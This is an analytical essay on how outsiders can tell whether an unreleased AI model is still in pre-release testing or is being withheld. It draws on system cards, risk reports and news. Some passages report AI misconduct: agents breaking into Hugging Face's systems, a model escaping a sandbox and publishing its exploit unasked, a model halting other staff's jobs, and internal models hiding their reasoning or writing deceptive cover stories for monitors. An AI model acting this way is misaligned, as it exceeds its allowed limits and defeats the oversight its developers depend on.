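# Pre-release testing or withheld capability: how to tell why an AI model has not been released

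## How a model gets from training to release

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to some of them. They also have models that nobody outside the company can use, and outsiders mostly learn of these by accident or because the company decides to mention them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Claude Mythos 5, until then the top of its range. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to offer it to anyone else. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions of its models that it routinely trains with no intention of releasing.

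That may be the whole story. But nobody reading the statement can tell whether Model 2 was unfinished, too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to share with competitors. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered most of these plausible. The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are pre-release testing and withholding. Pre-release testing is the work a developer does to learn whether a model is good and safe enough to release, and to fix what is not. Withholding is a decision not to offer a working model that the developer could offer, for some reason other than unfinished work. In both cases the model exists but outsiders can't use it. To tell them apart, an outsider has to know what ordinarily happens between the start of training and the first sale, because much of what looks like secrecy is the normal wait before release.

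### Training and checkpoints

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts that text well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic text produced by other models. If a run goes wrong numerically or produces a disappointing model, the developer goes back to an earlier save or drops the project. Outsiders see almost none of this while it is happening. OpenAI said on launch day that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, came out of its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

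Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good behaviour and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's reasoning models learn this way to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers return a model to this stage when someone finds a fault later. Anthropic, for example, changed the training of Mythos Preview at several points after early versions misbehaved.

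The training setup can also be at fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and put a longer hold on larger reinforcement learning runs for Astra's successors. The main one of those runs restarted on August 28. OpenAI also stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Outsiders know this because OpenAI chose to publish it, and they would find it very hard to detect a pause that a lab didn't disclose.

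Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Each is a complete model that someone could run. Most are backups, records of how an ability grew, or starting points for experiments, and the developer doesn't intend to release them. Some would be reckless to release, such as the "helpful-only" versions without safeguards that Anthropic keeps because testers can't measure how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. The slow human trials of Mythos Preview's biology skills used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic used automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model in the ways that mattered.

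Some models are only used inside the company that trained them. The inventory at the back of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a category for models that only Anthropic uses, for instance to produce training data or to score other models' answers during reinforcement learning. The August edition described a "Model 1" as well as Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 1 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff.

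Every large lab has unreleased models at all times. When a lab starts selling one generation, it is already training the next, and it still has snapshots and experiments from developing the current one. It is normal for a lab to have a stronger model than the ones it sells.

### Tests, inside and outside

Testing begins during training. Anthropic runs its automated evaluations on several snapshots of the model and judges it by both the release candidates and the trend that led up to them. Some tests measure ordinary ability, and others assess danger by checking whether the model helps people make weapons, can break into computers, or deceives its users or developer. The alignment part of the Mythos Preview assessment tested whether the model would act against its instructions or its developer's intentions. For that part, Anthropic's experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, generated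 at least tens of thousands more for targeted tests, and spent many hundreds of hours.

A model is usually sent back from this stage because it has a fault, which means more training, or a capability that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI's Astra had such a capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working attack that ran commands on the host machine. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, which meant stronger protections during development and before release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some number of weeks, partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and partly for extra safety work. A single delay can therefore result from a combination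 of an accident, a security upgrade and ordinary testing.

Outside groups also test models before launch. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber risk, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. For a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites testing by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The public generally reads about this testing in the developer's own launch document.

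Selected customers may also have the model by this stage, and leaks become more likely. In March 2026 a leaked draft blog post revealed that Anthropic had finished training Mythos. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was testing the model with a small group of early access customers, called this standard practice in the industry, and said the company was also "being deliberate" about the release because the model was so strong. Twelve days later Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. During those twelve days the delay appeared to be partly testing and partly withholding, and the company itself may not have settled the matter.

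A test that goes wrong can also reveal an unreleased model. The Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public already knew about, and a "more capable pre-release model" (quoted in MacRumors, 2026). The public learned of this second model, which was not Astra, because of the attack.

### Work inside the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this from mere development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value, though only inside the organisation. In practice, internal deployment and testing overlap. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its official announcement. Longer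 periods are common. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, estimate that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside their companies before release.

Before Mythos, Anthropic let employees use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It added a 24-hour review for Mythos because the signs of the model's strength during training were worrying. During the review, only a small group could use the model, while staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, they replayed a week of real coding requests from employees to see how the model handled them. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The staff found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. After research leadership reviewed the findings, Anthropic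 opened the model to its coding agents.

Testing before internal use missed the most serious problems. Over the following weeks Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. A simulated user told one version to break out of a sealed test computer and send the researcher a message. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on obscure but public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everybody's similar jobs. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first started using them. It says this is because automated tests are poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, rare faults need many sessions to appear, and a small test group can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work.

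This is a legitimate reason to start internal use early, because some faults can only be tested for by using the model under monitoring. It is also a convenient one, since a developer wants its best model writing code anyway, and Anthropic elsewhere describes Mythos Preview as heavily used internally for coding and data generation. It is hard to tell from outside how much each reason counted. OpenAI has since adopted a similar arrangement for Astra. A new version must pass alignment tests that can block it, then go through a period of restricted use before staff get broad access to it as a coding agent. Automatic monitors watch the model throughout and page a human who can stop the work.

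Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of the usual signals, such as user reports, independent research or competitors' scrutiny, and that information comes out only when the company discloses it. That is mostly right, but a little too strong after July 2026, because when an internal model breaks into someone else's computers, their owner may notice.

### Release to some, and release to all

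In a restricted release, the developer gives access to chosen outside users. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook on catastrophic risk, had not required it to restrict the release. Anthropic still held its alignment assessment of the model to the standard it sets for a full public release. By late May it was planning to release models of Mythos's level to all customers within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Restricted releases are fairly visible, since partners know about them and the developer usually announces them, but the list of partners may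 stay private. OpenAI, for example, declined to name the first organisations to get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities.

General release means access for anyone who accepts the terms and pays the price, but customers may still not get everything the model can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguard classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5, which it assessed alongside, scores far higher. Astra was at two stages at once in September 2026, because the model was on broad release but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber capabilities. Testing also continues after launch. Within three weeks, OpenAI had corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

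### System cards and risk reports

Most of the detail above comes from system cards and risk reports. A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The developer normally publishes it at release, and the Mythos Preview card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not making generally available. A risk report covers the company's models together, including those it runs only internally, as well as security and monitoring. Anthropic piloted the format in Anthropic (2025), cutting some text for safety or commercial reasons, though METR saw the uncut version. Anthropic now expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026).

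A model that is never released will usually have no system card, so if it is documented anywhere, it will be in a risk report. Laws now require some disclosure too. However, risk reports go out of date quickly. In the February inventory, Anthropic stated that none of its internal models was more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but on February 24 its staff began using an early version of Mythos. The most likely explanation is that the inventory had a cut-off date, as the August report did when it was published on August 14 and covered events only up to July 15. Outside review is also partial. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards.

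### How this differs from ordinary software

Much of this process also happens at ordinary software companies. Engineers run early builds on their own machines, staff use the product before customers do, volunteers get a beta version, and managers cancel some products that work. A checkpoint is something like a nightly build, and a restricted release resembles a closed beta. Unreleased versions are normal at a software company and don't usually arouse suspicion. Internal AI systems, however, may have no clear versions. Kwon and Casper point out that without customers who need stability, a developer can keep adjusting a model and connecting it to other systems, so there is no particular day on which it becomes a finished product.

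The larger difference is that an AI model can cause harm or do valuable work before it is released. An unreleased model could, for example, break into another company's servers. A strong general model can also write the code, produce the training data and run some of the experiments for its own successor. Stix and colleagues describe this as automating an AI company's scarcest labour, its researchers, and expect it to help whoever is ahead get further ahead. Some ordinary software is also useful in-house, and Google's internal-only coding assistant, which Delaney and Acharya mention, is partly an example of this. But a software firm that shelves a finished product gives up nearly all the return on it, while an AI developer that withholds a model may keep a large part.

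## What it means to withhold a capability

Withholding a capability requires a decision, and a company with an unreleased model may not have made one yet. It may still be training the model or testing its safety. A workable definition of withholding has four conditions: the capability exists, the developer knows it exists, the developer could offer it to outsiders, and the developer declines for some reason other than unfinished work. Without any one of these, the term would also cover cases where nobody is holding anything back.

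### The four conditions

A company can withhold a capability only after it has trained a model that has it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a dispute in and around the two companies. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want the companies to stop training new ones. Keeping a trained model for internal use would be withholding, but not training it would be a different kind of restraint, because the company's own staff wouldn't have the model either. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. That may postpone a release, but nobody inside or outside the company has the model during the delay.

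To withhold a capability, a developer also has to know that its model has it. Stix and colleagues think that AI companies may learn what their systems can do largely by using them and by watching early users. If so, a model could be on sale for months before anyone noticed a particular ability, and it would be odd to accuse the developer of hiding it. It is also getting harder for developers to know what their models can do. According to Axios, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

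A company could avoid meeting the knowledge condition by not looking for the capability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry about governance, that developers who must publish what they find may scrutinise their own practices less closely. A developer that skips a test because it expects an awkward result should probably count as knowing about the capability.

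Most arguments about withholding are over the "could offer" condition. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had better models than GPT-5 but "we just can't offer them", because it lacked the computing capacity, according to Fortune (2025). If that was literally true, OpenAI was not withholding those models, because it was unable to offer them.

A government can also withhold a working model by legal order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic argued that the order was so broad that it had to switch both models off for everyone, and customers lost access overnight. The company called the order a misunderstanding and was trying to restore access.

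Finally, the reason for not releasing the capability has to be something other than unfinished work. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Without this condition, OpenAI would count as having withheld GPT-4 during that time, and nearly every developer would count as having withheld nearly every model. But no model is ever perfect, so a company could always point to something left to do. Work should therefore count as unfinished only if somebody is doing it and its success would lead to release.

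### What would have to change?

One way to apply the definition is to ask what would have to change before the developer released the model. If the model must first pass its tests, it is in pre-release testing. If the developer must first get more chips, the reason is a shortage. If rivals must first lose the ability to copy the model, the developer is withholding it for strategic reasons.

The summer of 2026 had some fairly clear examples of withheld capabilities. The Commerce Department's directive blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on July 1, less than three weeks later. According to Anthropic's account in Insurance Journal, the company needed better safeguards before a general release of models at Mythos's level.

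GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of customers on June 26 after a request from the Trump administration, and the US government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also mentions several weeks spent looking for weaknesses and hardening the system, and promises general availability "in the coming weeks". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on July 8 that the general rollout would start the next day. In those two weeks, the government may have changed its view, OpenAI may have learned enough from the preview, or both may have happened, and the release date is consistent with all three.

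This is a general weakness of the test. Outsiders can apply it only after a release, and by then several things have usually changed at once.

It also goes wrong when either of two reasons would be enough on its own. In spring 2026 the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more companies, on top of the 50 or so organisations that already had it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-release programme. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives two concerns: what Mythos could do to other people's software, and officials' belief that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. If either concern would have been enough for a refusal, then neither more chips alone nor better safeguards alone would have changed the decision, and someone who varied one thing at a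 time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Only the people who made the decision can say what combination of changes would lead to release, and even they may disagree about the facts. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that "Compute is not a constraint".

The test works best when the developer names its condition for release in advance, because outsiders can then see whether a release follows once the condition is met. Anthropic has named no such condition for Model 2.

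### What a developer can hold back

The simplest way to withhold a capability is to withhold the whole model. Outsiders can then use it only by stealing it or getting help from an insider.

A developer can also sell a model and hold back one of its capabilities. Fable 5, for example, is built on Mythos but has safeguards that restrict its cybersecurity abilities. The model still has those abilities, so this is less secure than withholding the whole model. Officials told Anthropic that they had issued the June directive after learning of a technique for bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow, unlocking the abilities in one specific instance, and that it could draw similar capabilities out of other public models such as GPT-5.5. Both sides could be right, since the safeguards may work in most cases and a government may care more about the exception.

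By a strict definition, this second kind of withholding is very common. Most chatbots on the market refuse some requests, and the developer normally has, or could easily make, a helpful-only version. Stix and colleagues note that companies keep these versions from the public to prevent misuse. Such ordinary security withholding is little help in judging whether the lab has a smarter model in reserve.

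A withheld technique, such as a training method or a way of running a model, is harder to detect. Charnock and colleagues point out that using more computation while a model answers can raise its effective capability far beyond what its training alone would suggest. So a lab could sell a model with a modest computation allowance per question and run the same model on its own research problems with a far larger one. The lab could then do things its customers couldn't, even without a secret model. Whether that counts as withholding depends on whether a customer could buy the larger allowance. Technology companies routinely keep trade secrets, so keeping a technique private is weak evidence of anything unusual.

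A company can also withhold the knowledge that a model exists. Anthropic hadn't told the public about Mythos before the leak of March 2026. The leaked draft was laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date, which suggested to Fortune that it was part of a planned launch. Anthropic therefore probably meant to keep the secret for a few weeks at most. Such secrets can last longer. Stix and colleagues cite a journalist's account in which an Anthropic employee said the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT" in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

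A developer can also demonstrate a capability without releasing the model. Mills reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Some people following the debate about internal-only models would go further and have companies keep their strongest models internal while selling products built on them, for instance in science and mathematics. Customers would get part of the capability without direct access to the model.

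### Which reasons count

A company can withhold a capability for security or strategic reasons, and calling this "withholding" doesn't imply wrongdoing. For example, a company that refuses to sell a working tool for breaking into banks is withholding it, and most people would want the company to do so.

Security reasons for withholding a model overlap with unfinished work, because the missing piece is often a safeguard still being built. For example, Google said in September 2026 that it would give Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to avoid misuse by hackers, and that it would gather testers' feedback before making the model widely available. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* calls this withholding, while Google calls it a "phased approach". These descriptions differ mostly in wording if Google would release Argon once the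 testers were satisfied, but they differ in substance if Argon stays restricted after that.

A government request is harder to classify than an order. OpenAI could in principle have refused the administration's request over GPT-5.6 Sol. It had a working model and customers, and it chose to comply, so all four conditions hold if the request was the reason for the delay. But OpenAI announced its staggered rollout two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, so the request carried some of the force of an order. It seems fairest to call this withholding and to hold both the company and the government responsible. Washington has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and a delay caused by that process would also be only partly a testing delay.

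Two parties can also withhold the same model from different groups. In spring 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and the White House kept it from 70 additional companies.

Cost and lack of capacity are the disputed reasons. A company that can't serve a model to hundreds of millions of people may still be able to serve it to a few thousand at a high price, so Altman's remark is a less clear case of "can't" than it sounds. Fortune's paraphrase was that OpenAI couldn't deploy the models *broadly*. A lab also chooses how to divide its chips between customers, research and the next training run, so if it lacks capacity for a model because it gave that capacity to its own researchers, the shortage is partly a decision. A reasonable rule is to accept cost as an innocent explanation when the developer would sell the model at a price that covers the cost of running it, but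 finds no buyers. If it won't sell at any price, it has another reason for withholding the model.

### Some hard cases

The four conditions apply to a capability rather than to a particular checkpoint. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint in March and a better one in April, and releases the April version. The March checkpoint exists, the developer knows what it can do and could start selling it tomorrow, and unfinished work isn't the reason it is unreleased, since nobody is working on it any more. It seems to meet all four conditions, but the developer isn't withholding a capability, because the April model can already do everything the March checkpoint could. If the developer hasn't released the April model either, the conditions should be applied to what that model can do. There is an exception when the older version can do something its successor can't, for example because later training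 taught the successor to refuse.

A lab may train a very large model and use it only for distillation, which means training smaller and cheaper models on its outputs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports an interview with a researcher who expects this. The researcher says the lab would keep the large model back because it is "not economical" to sell and because selling it "risks distillation" by a rival. The lab then has both a disputed reason, cost, and a strategic one, preventing copying. One way to separate them is to ask whether the lab would release the model if it became cheap to run, and whether it would if copying became impossible. If only the first change would lead to a release, the lab was saving money. The lab withholds very little capability from the public if the best small model is nearly as capable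 as the large one.

A model whose testing keeps being extended is harder to classify. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a voice-generating model, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024. They add that OpenAI used the early prototype for safety research and to inform its safeguards, and they call this caution commendable. It may well have been, but an outsider can't tell whether a company spent a year on careful safety work or just held back a product.

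Pre-release testing becomes withholding when a good result would no longer lead to a release. Suppose a model passes its tests in June, but the managers ask for another round because no rival has anything comparable and there is no hurry. In July the same engineers run much the same tests on the same model, but the company is now withholding it, because the managers would not release it after another pass. Nobody has announced the change, and the engineers may not have noticed it. The change can also go the other way, when a company that has decided against release starts building the safeguards that would allow one.

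An outsider has more reason to believe that a model is still being tested if the developer published a pass mark beforehand and explains each extension of testing with a new finding. Unexplained extensions are suspicious, especially repeated ones, though a company may have good reason not to publish some findings, such as a new way to attack browsers.

The last case, which may now be the most important, is a model that fails its tests but stays in use inside the company. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that both have struggled to make them safe enough to release. These models are unfinished if people are working on the faults and expect to fix them. If nobody expects a fix, the company has in effect decided to keep them, which is security withholding. Some of these insiders think the control problem is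 fixable and others aren't convinced, so two colleagues could classify the same model differently.

Whether it is hypocritical for a company to use a model that failed its safety tests depends on which tests it failed. If the model would help a stranger make a weapon, limiting its use to known and monitored employees removes most of the danger. If it deceives the people supervising it, keeping it inside the company helps much less, because there it can reach the company's code and the training of its successors. Some reported faults are of this worse kind. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the humans monitoring them.

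### Two definitions of internal deployment

Whether a company withholds a model is a separate question from whether it uses the model internally, and researchers disagree on what counts as internal deployment. The definition from Stix and colleagues, which Kwon and Casper share, covers only systems available *exclusively* to their developer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adapts this definition, noting that an internal model may later become public or stay internal permanently.

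Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks" within the lab, whether or not anyone else can use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as writing machine learning code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. They argue that most of the concerns about internal deployment don't depend on exclusivity. For example, a model that can slip a flaw into the training of its successor is about as concerning if customers can use it too. They propose a separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use. They think these carry some risks of their own because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced ones can do, and so how bad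 a theft would be.

The two definitions sort the same models differently:

| Case | Internally deployed, for Stix and colleagues? | Internally deployed, for Charnock and colleagues? | Withheld from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on general sale that also writes the developer's training code | No | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview in April 2026, used by staff and by selected organisations | No | Yes | Yes |
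| Model 2, used by staff for coding and data generation | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A superseded checkpoint in storage that nobody runs | Only if staff can still use it | No | No |

The exclusive definition has the advantage of identifying the models that nobody outside the developer can examine. But under it, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed as soon as the first partner got access, even though Anthropic kept using it. The definition by tasks avoids that problem and separates what the developer does with a model from who else can use it. That makes it more useful for working out why a company hasn't released a model, because heavy internal use then needs an explanation but doesn't settle by definition whether the company is withholding anything.

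### Does the reason matter?

One could object that distinguishing between these motives misses the point. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, doesn't discuss withholding, but its argument applies. Most AI safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model before public release. METR thinks this suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger people who have never used it, even before anyone has bought it.

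METR gives three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model and use it to cause harm. Employees could misuse it in secret. Even during training, the model could act as an agent and pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers. A company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model from sale, and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the model can be stolen for as long as its weights exist.

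None of this depends on why the company hasn't released the model. It makes no difference to a thief whether a model is in testing or kept back for competitive reasons. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before deployment. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later, in which a pre-release model took part, supported this argument. In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

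This seems right as an argument about danger. Withholding a dangerous model from sale prevents customers from misusing it, but thieves could still steal it, employees could still misuse it, and the model itself could still behave harmfully. Heavy internal use may increase that last risk. The argument therefore also corrects the common assumption that a company makes a dangerous model safe by withholding it for security reasons.

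People also want to know how far the public is behind and for how long, which depends heavily on the motive for withholding the model. A delay caused by a chip shortage ends when the chips arrive. Testing ends when the model passes or the company gives up on it. A government order can end in weeks, as the one against Fable 5 did. Security withholding lasts until someone builds adequate safeguards, which took Anthropic a couple of months for Mythos-level models and might take far longer for a model that deceives its monitors. Strategic withholding has no natural end, because the advantage that justifies it may grow the longer it goes on. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected labs to release them. If labs do keep these models internal for strategic reasons, the gap could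 become permanent, though it probably won't if the reason is a lack of chips.

The remedy also depends on why a lab is withholding a model. Better safeguards won't persuade a lab to release a model it is holding back to protect its lead, and a rule forcing labs to share their models would be reckless if the model helps people attack hospitals. The motive also matters when judging secrecy about a model's existence. METR concedes that such secrecy gives some protection against theft, since people can't plan to steal a model they haven't heard of, but objects that it exposes the public to a risk without their knowledge or consent.

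METR wants labs to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, secure the weights before training anything stronger, monitor internal use, publish how they make these decisions, and protect whistleblowers. A regulator could require all of this without finding out why a company kept a model to itself. That is a large practical advantage, because anyone who wants to close the gap between internal and public models has to find out the reason first.

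## Why a lab would hold a model back, and why it would release it

A lab that withholds a saleable model gives up revenue, so it needs a reason that outweighs the loss. Withholding a model for competitive advantage is worthwhile only if three claims are true: the model speeds up the lab's own research, selling it would help rivals catch up, and the resulting lead is worth more than the lost sales. Delaney and Acharya made the competitive case in August 2025 by asking why a company would give competitors the tools that accelerate its own work. The evidence for the three claims is uneven.

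### Does the model speed up research?

There is decent evidence that it does. In June 2026, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that Anthropic's researchers were using Fable 5 and Mythos to automate much of their work. One employee had barely written a line of code since Fable arrived, and another had written almost none in a month at the company. Anthropic's business plan also depends on this automation. In October it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on the thezvi blog, takes the core of the plan to be "closing the loop", or having models build their own successors. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

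Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount, though. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues held with AI researchers. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If engineers write code twice as fast but wait as long for chips to run their experiments, research speeds up by much less than a factor of two.

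A bigger problem for the argument is that the lab gets the speed-up whether or not it sells the model. Anthropic sells Fable, and its researchers use it too. Withholding a model adds to the lab's lead only if it denies rivals the same help or frees chips that would otherwise serve customers. One participant in the study guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, a lab short of chips would rather run the model for itself than rent it out, even if no rival would use it.

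### Would selling it help rivals?

A rival that buys access to the model can use it to write research code or distil its answers into a model of its own. Anthropic has built safeguards into Fable that stop outsiders from using it for frontier AI development. According to Transformer, the company first hid these safeguards from users to make them harder to get around, then disclosed them after an outcry. Anthropic's stated reason for the safeguards was to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage. Transformer also mentions profit as a motive, and a theory that Anthropic wants a big enough lead to be able to pause later.

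These safeguards weaken the case for withholding a whole model because, if they work, a lab can sell the model and still deny rivals the most useful part. They may not work very well, since researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours and came close to a universal method of bypassing them within days. But a rival that wants to distil a model needs a very large number of answers, which a lab is more likely to notice than one clever prompt.

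How much a rival gains also depends on what it already has. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. A company gains little from buying your model if its own is comparable, and more if it is further behind, though it may then catch up without your help. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. Distillation, published methods and staff who change employers could each explain part of why the gap is so short.

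### Is the lead worth the lost sales?

This is currently the weakest of the three claims. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its October prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A lab that skips a generation therefore loses the product most of its customers pay for. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. Some customers would stay with an older model, but *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that many customers have no long-term contract and that five of them bring in about a quarter of the revenue. The lab also wouldn't save much on chips, because it has to pay for many of them even if it doesn't use them.

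Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that a month of exclusive use adds 0.1 month to a lab's lead and costs it $500 million in lost profit. Ten such months would add one month of lead and cost $5 billion, so holding back pays only if a month of lead is worth more than $5 billion. In general, the break-even value is the monthly loss divided by the monthly gain in lead. All the figures in this table are invented:

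| Case | Lead gained per month of holding back | Profit lost per month | A month of lead must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 month | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Research gains five times larger | 0.5 month | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Close rival | 0.05 month | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Close rival and larger research gains | 0.25 month | $1 billion | $4 billion |

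Larger research gains make holding back more attractive, so people expect more of it as models get better at AI research. A close rival has the opposite effect on the break-even value, because it already has a good model. Withholding the lab's model therefore slows the rival down less, and the lab's customers have somewhere else to go. But a close rival may also make each month of lead more valuable. An extra month probably matters little to a lab that is already a year ahead, but it might decide who first automates AI research if the lead is only a month. The break-even calculation doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

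Five billion dollars is half of one percent of a $1 trillion valuation, so a manager who believed the 0.1 figure could easily persuade himself to hold the model back. He should first ask what else would give the lab a month of lead. If $5 billion of extra chips would do it, the lab may as well release the model and spend the revenue on chips. If nobody has chips to sell, the money is less useful and holding back looks better. Anthropic's prospectus describes the market for computing as intensely competitive, so such a shortage is possible.

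The 0.1 figure matters most, and outsiders know less about it than about the other numbers. It is also unlikely to stay constant. In the starting case, holding the model back for six months would gain 0.6 month and cost $3 billion, but only if no rival catches up and no more customers leave in the meantime.

### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Misuse is the security reason that best fits a decision not to sell a model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers used a product that was already on sale, and a stronger model would presumably have helped them more. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that people may get around its safeguards and that it may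 fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. Restricting sales is a sensible response for a lab that doubts its safeguards.

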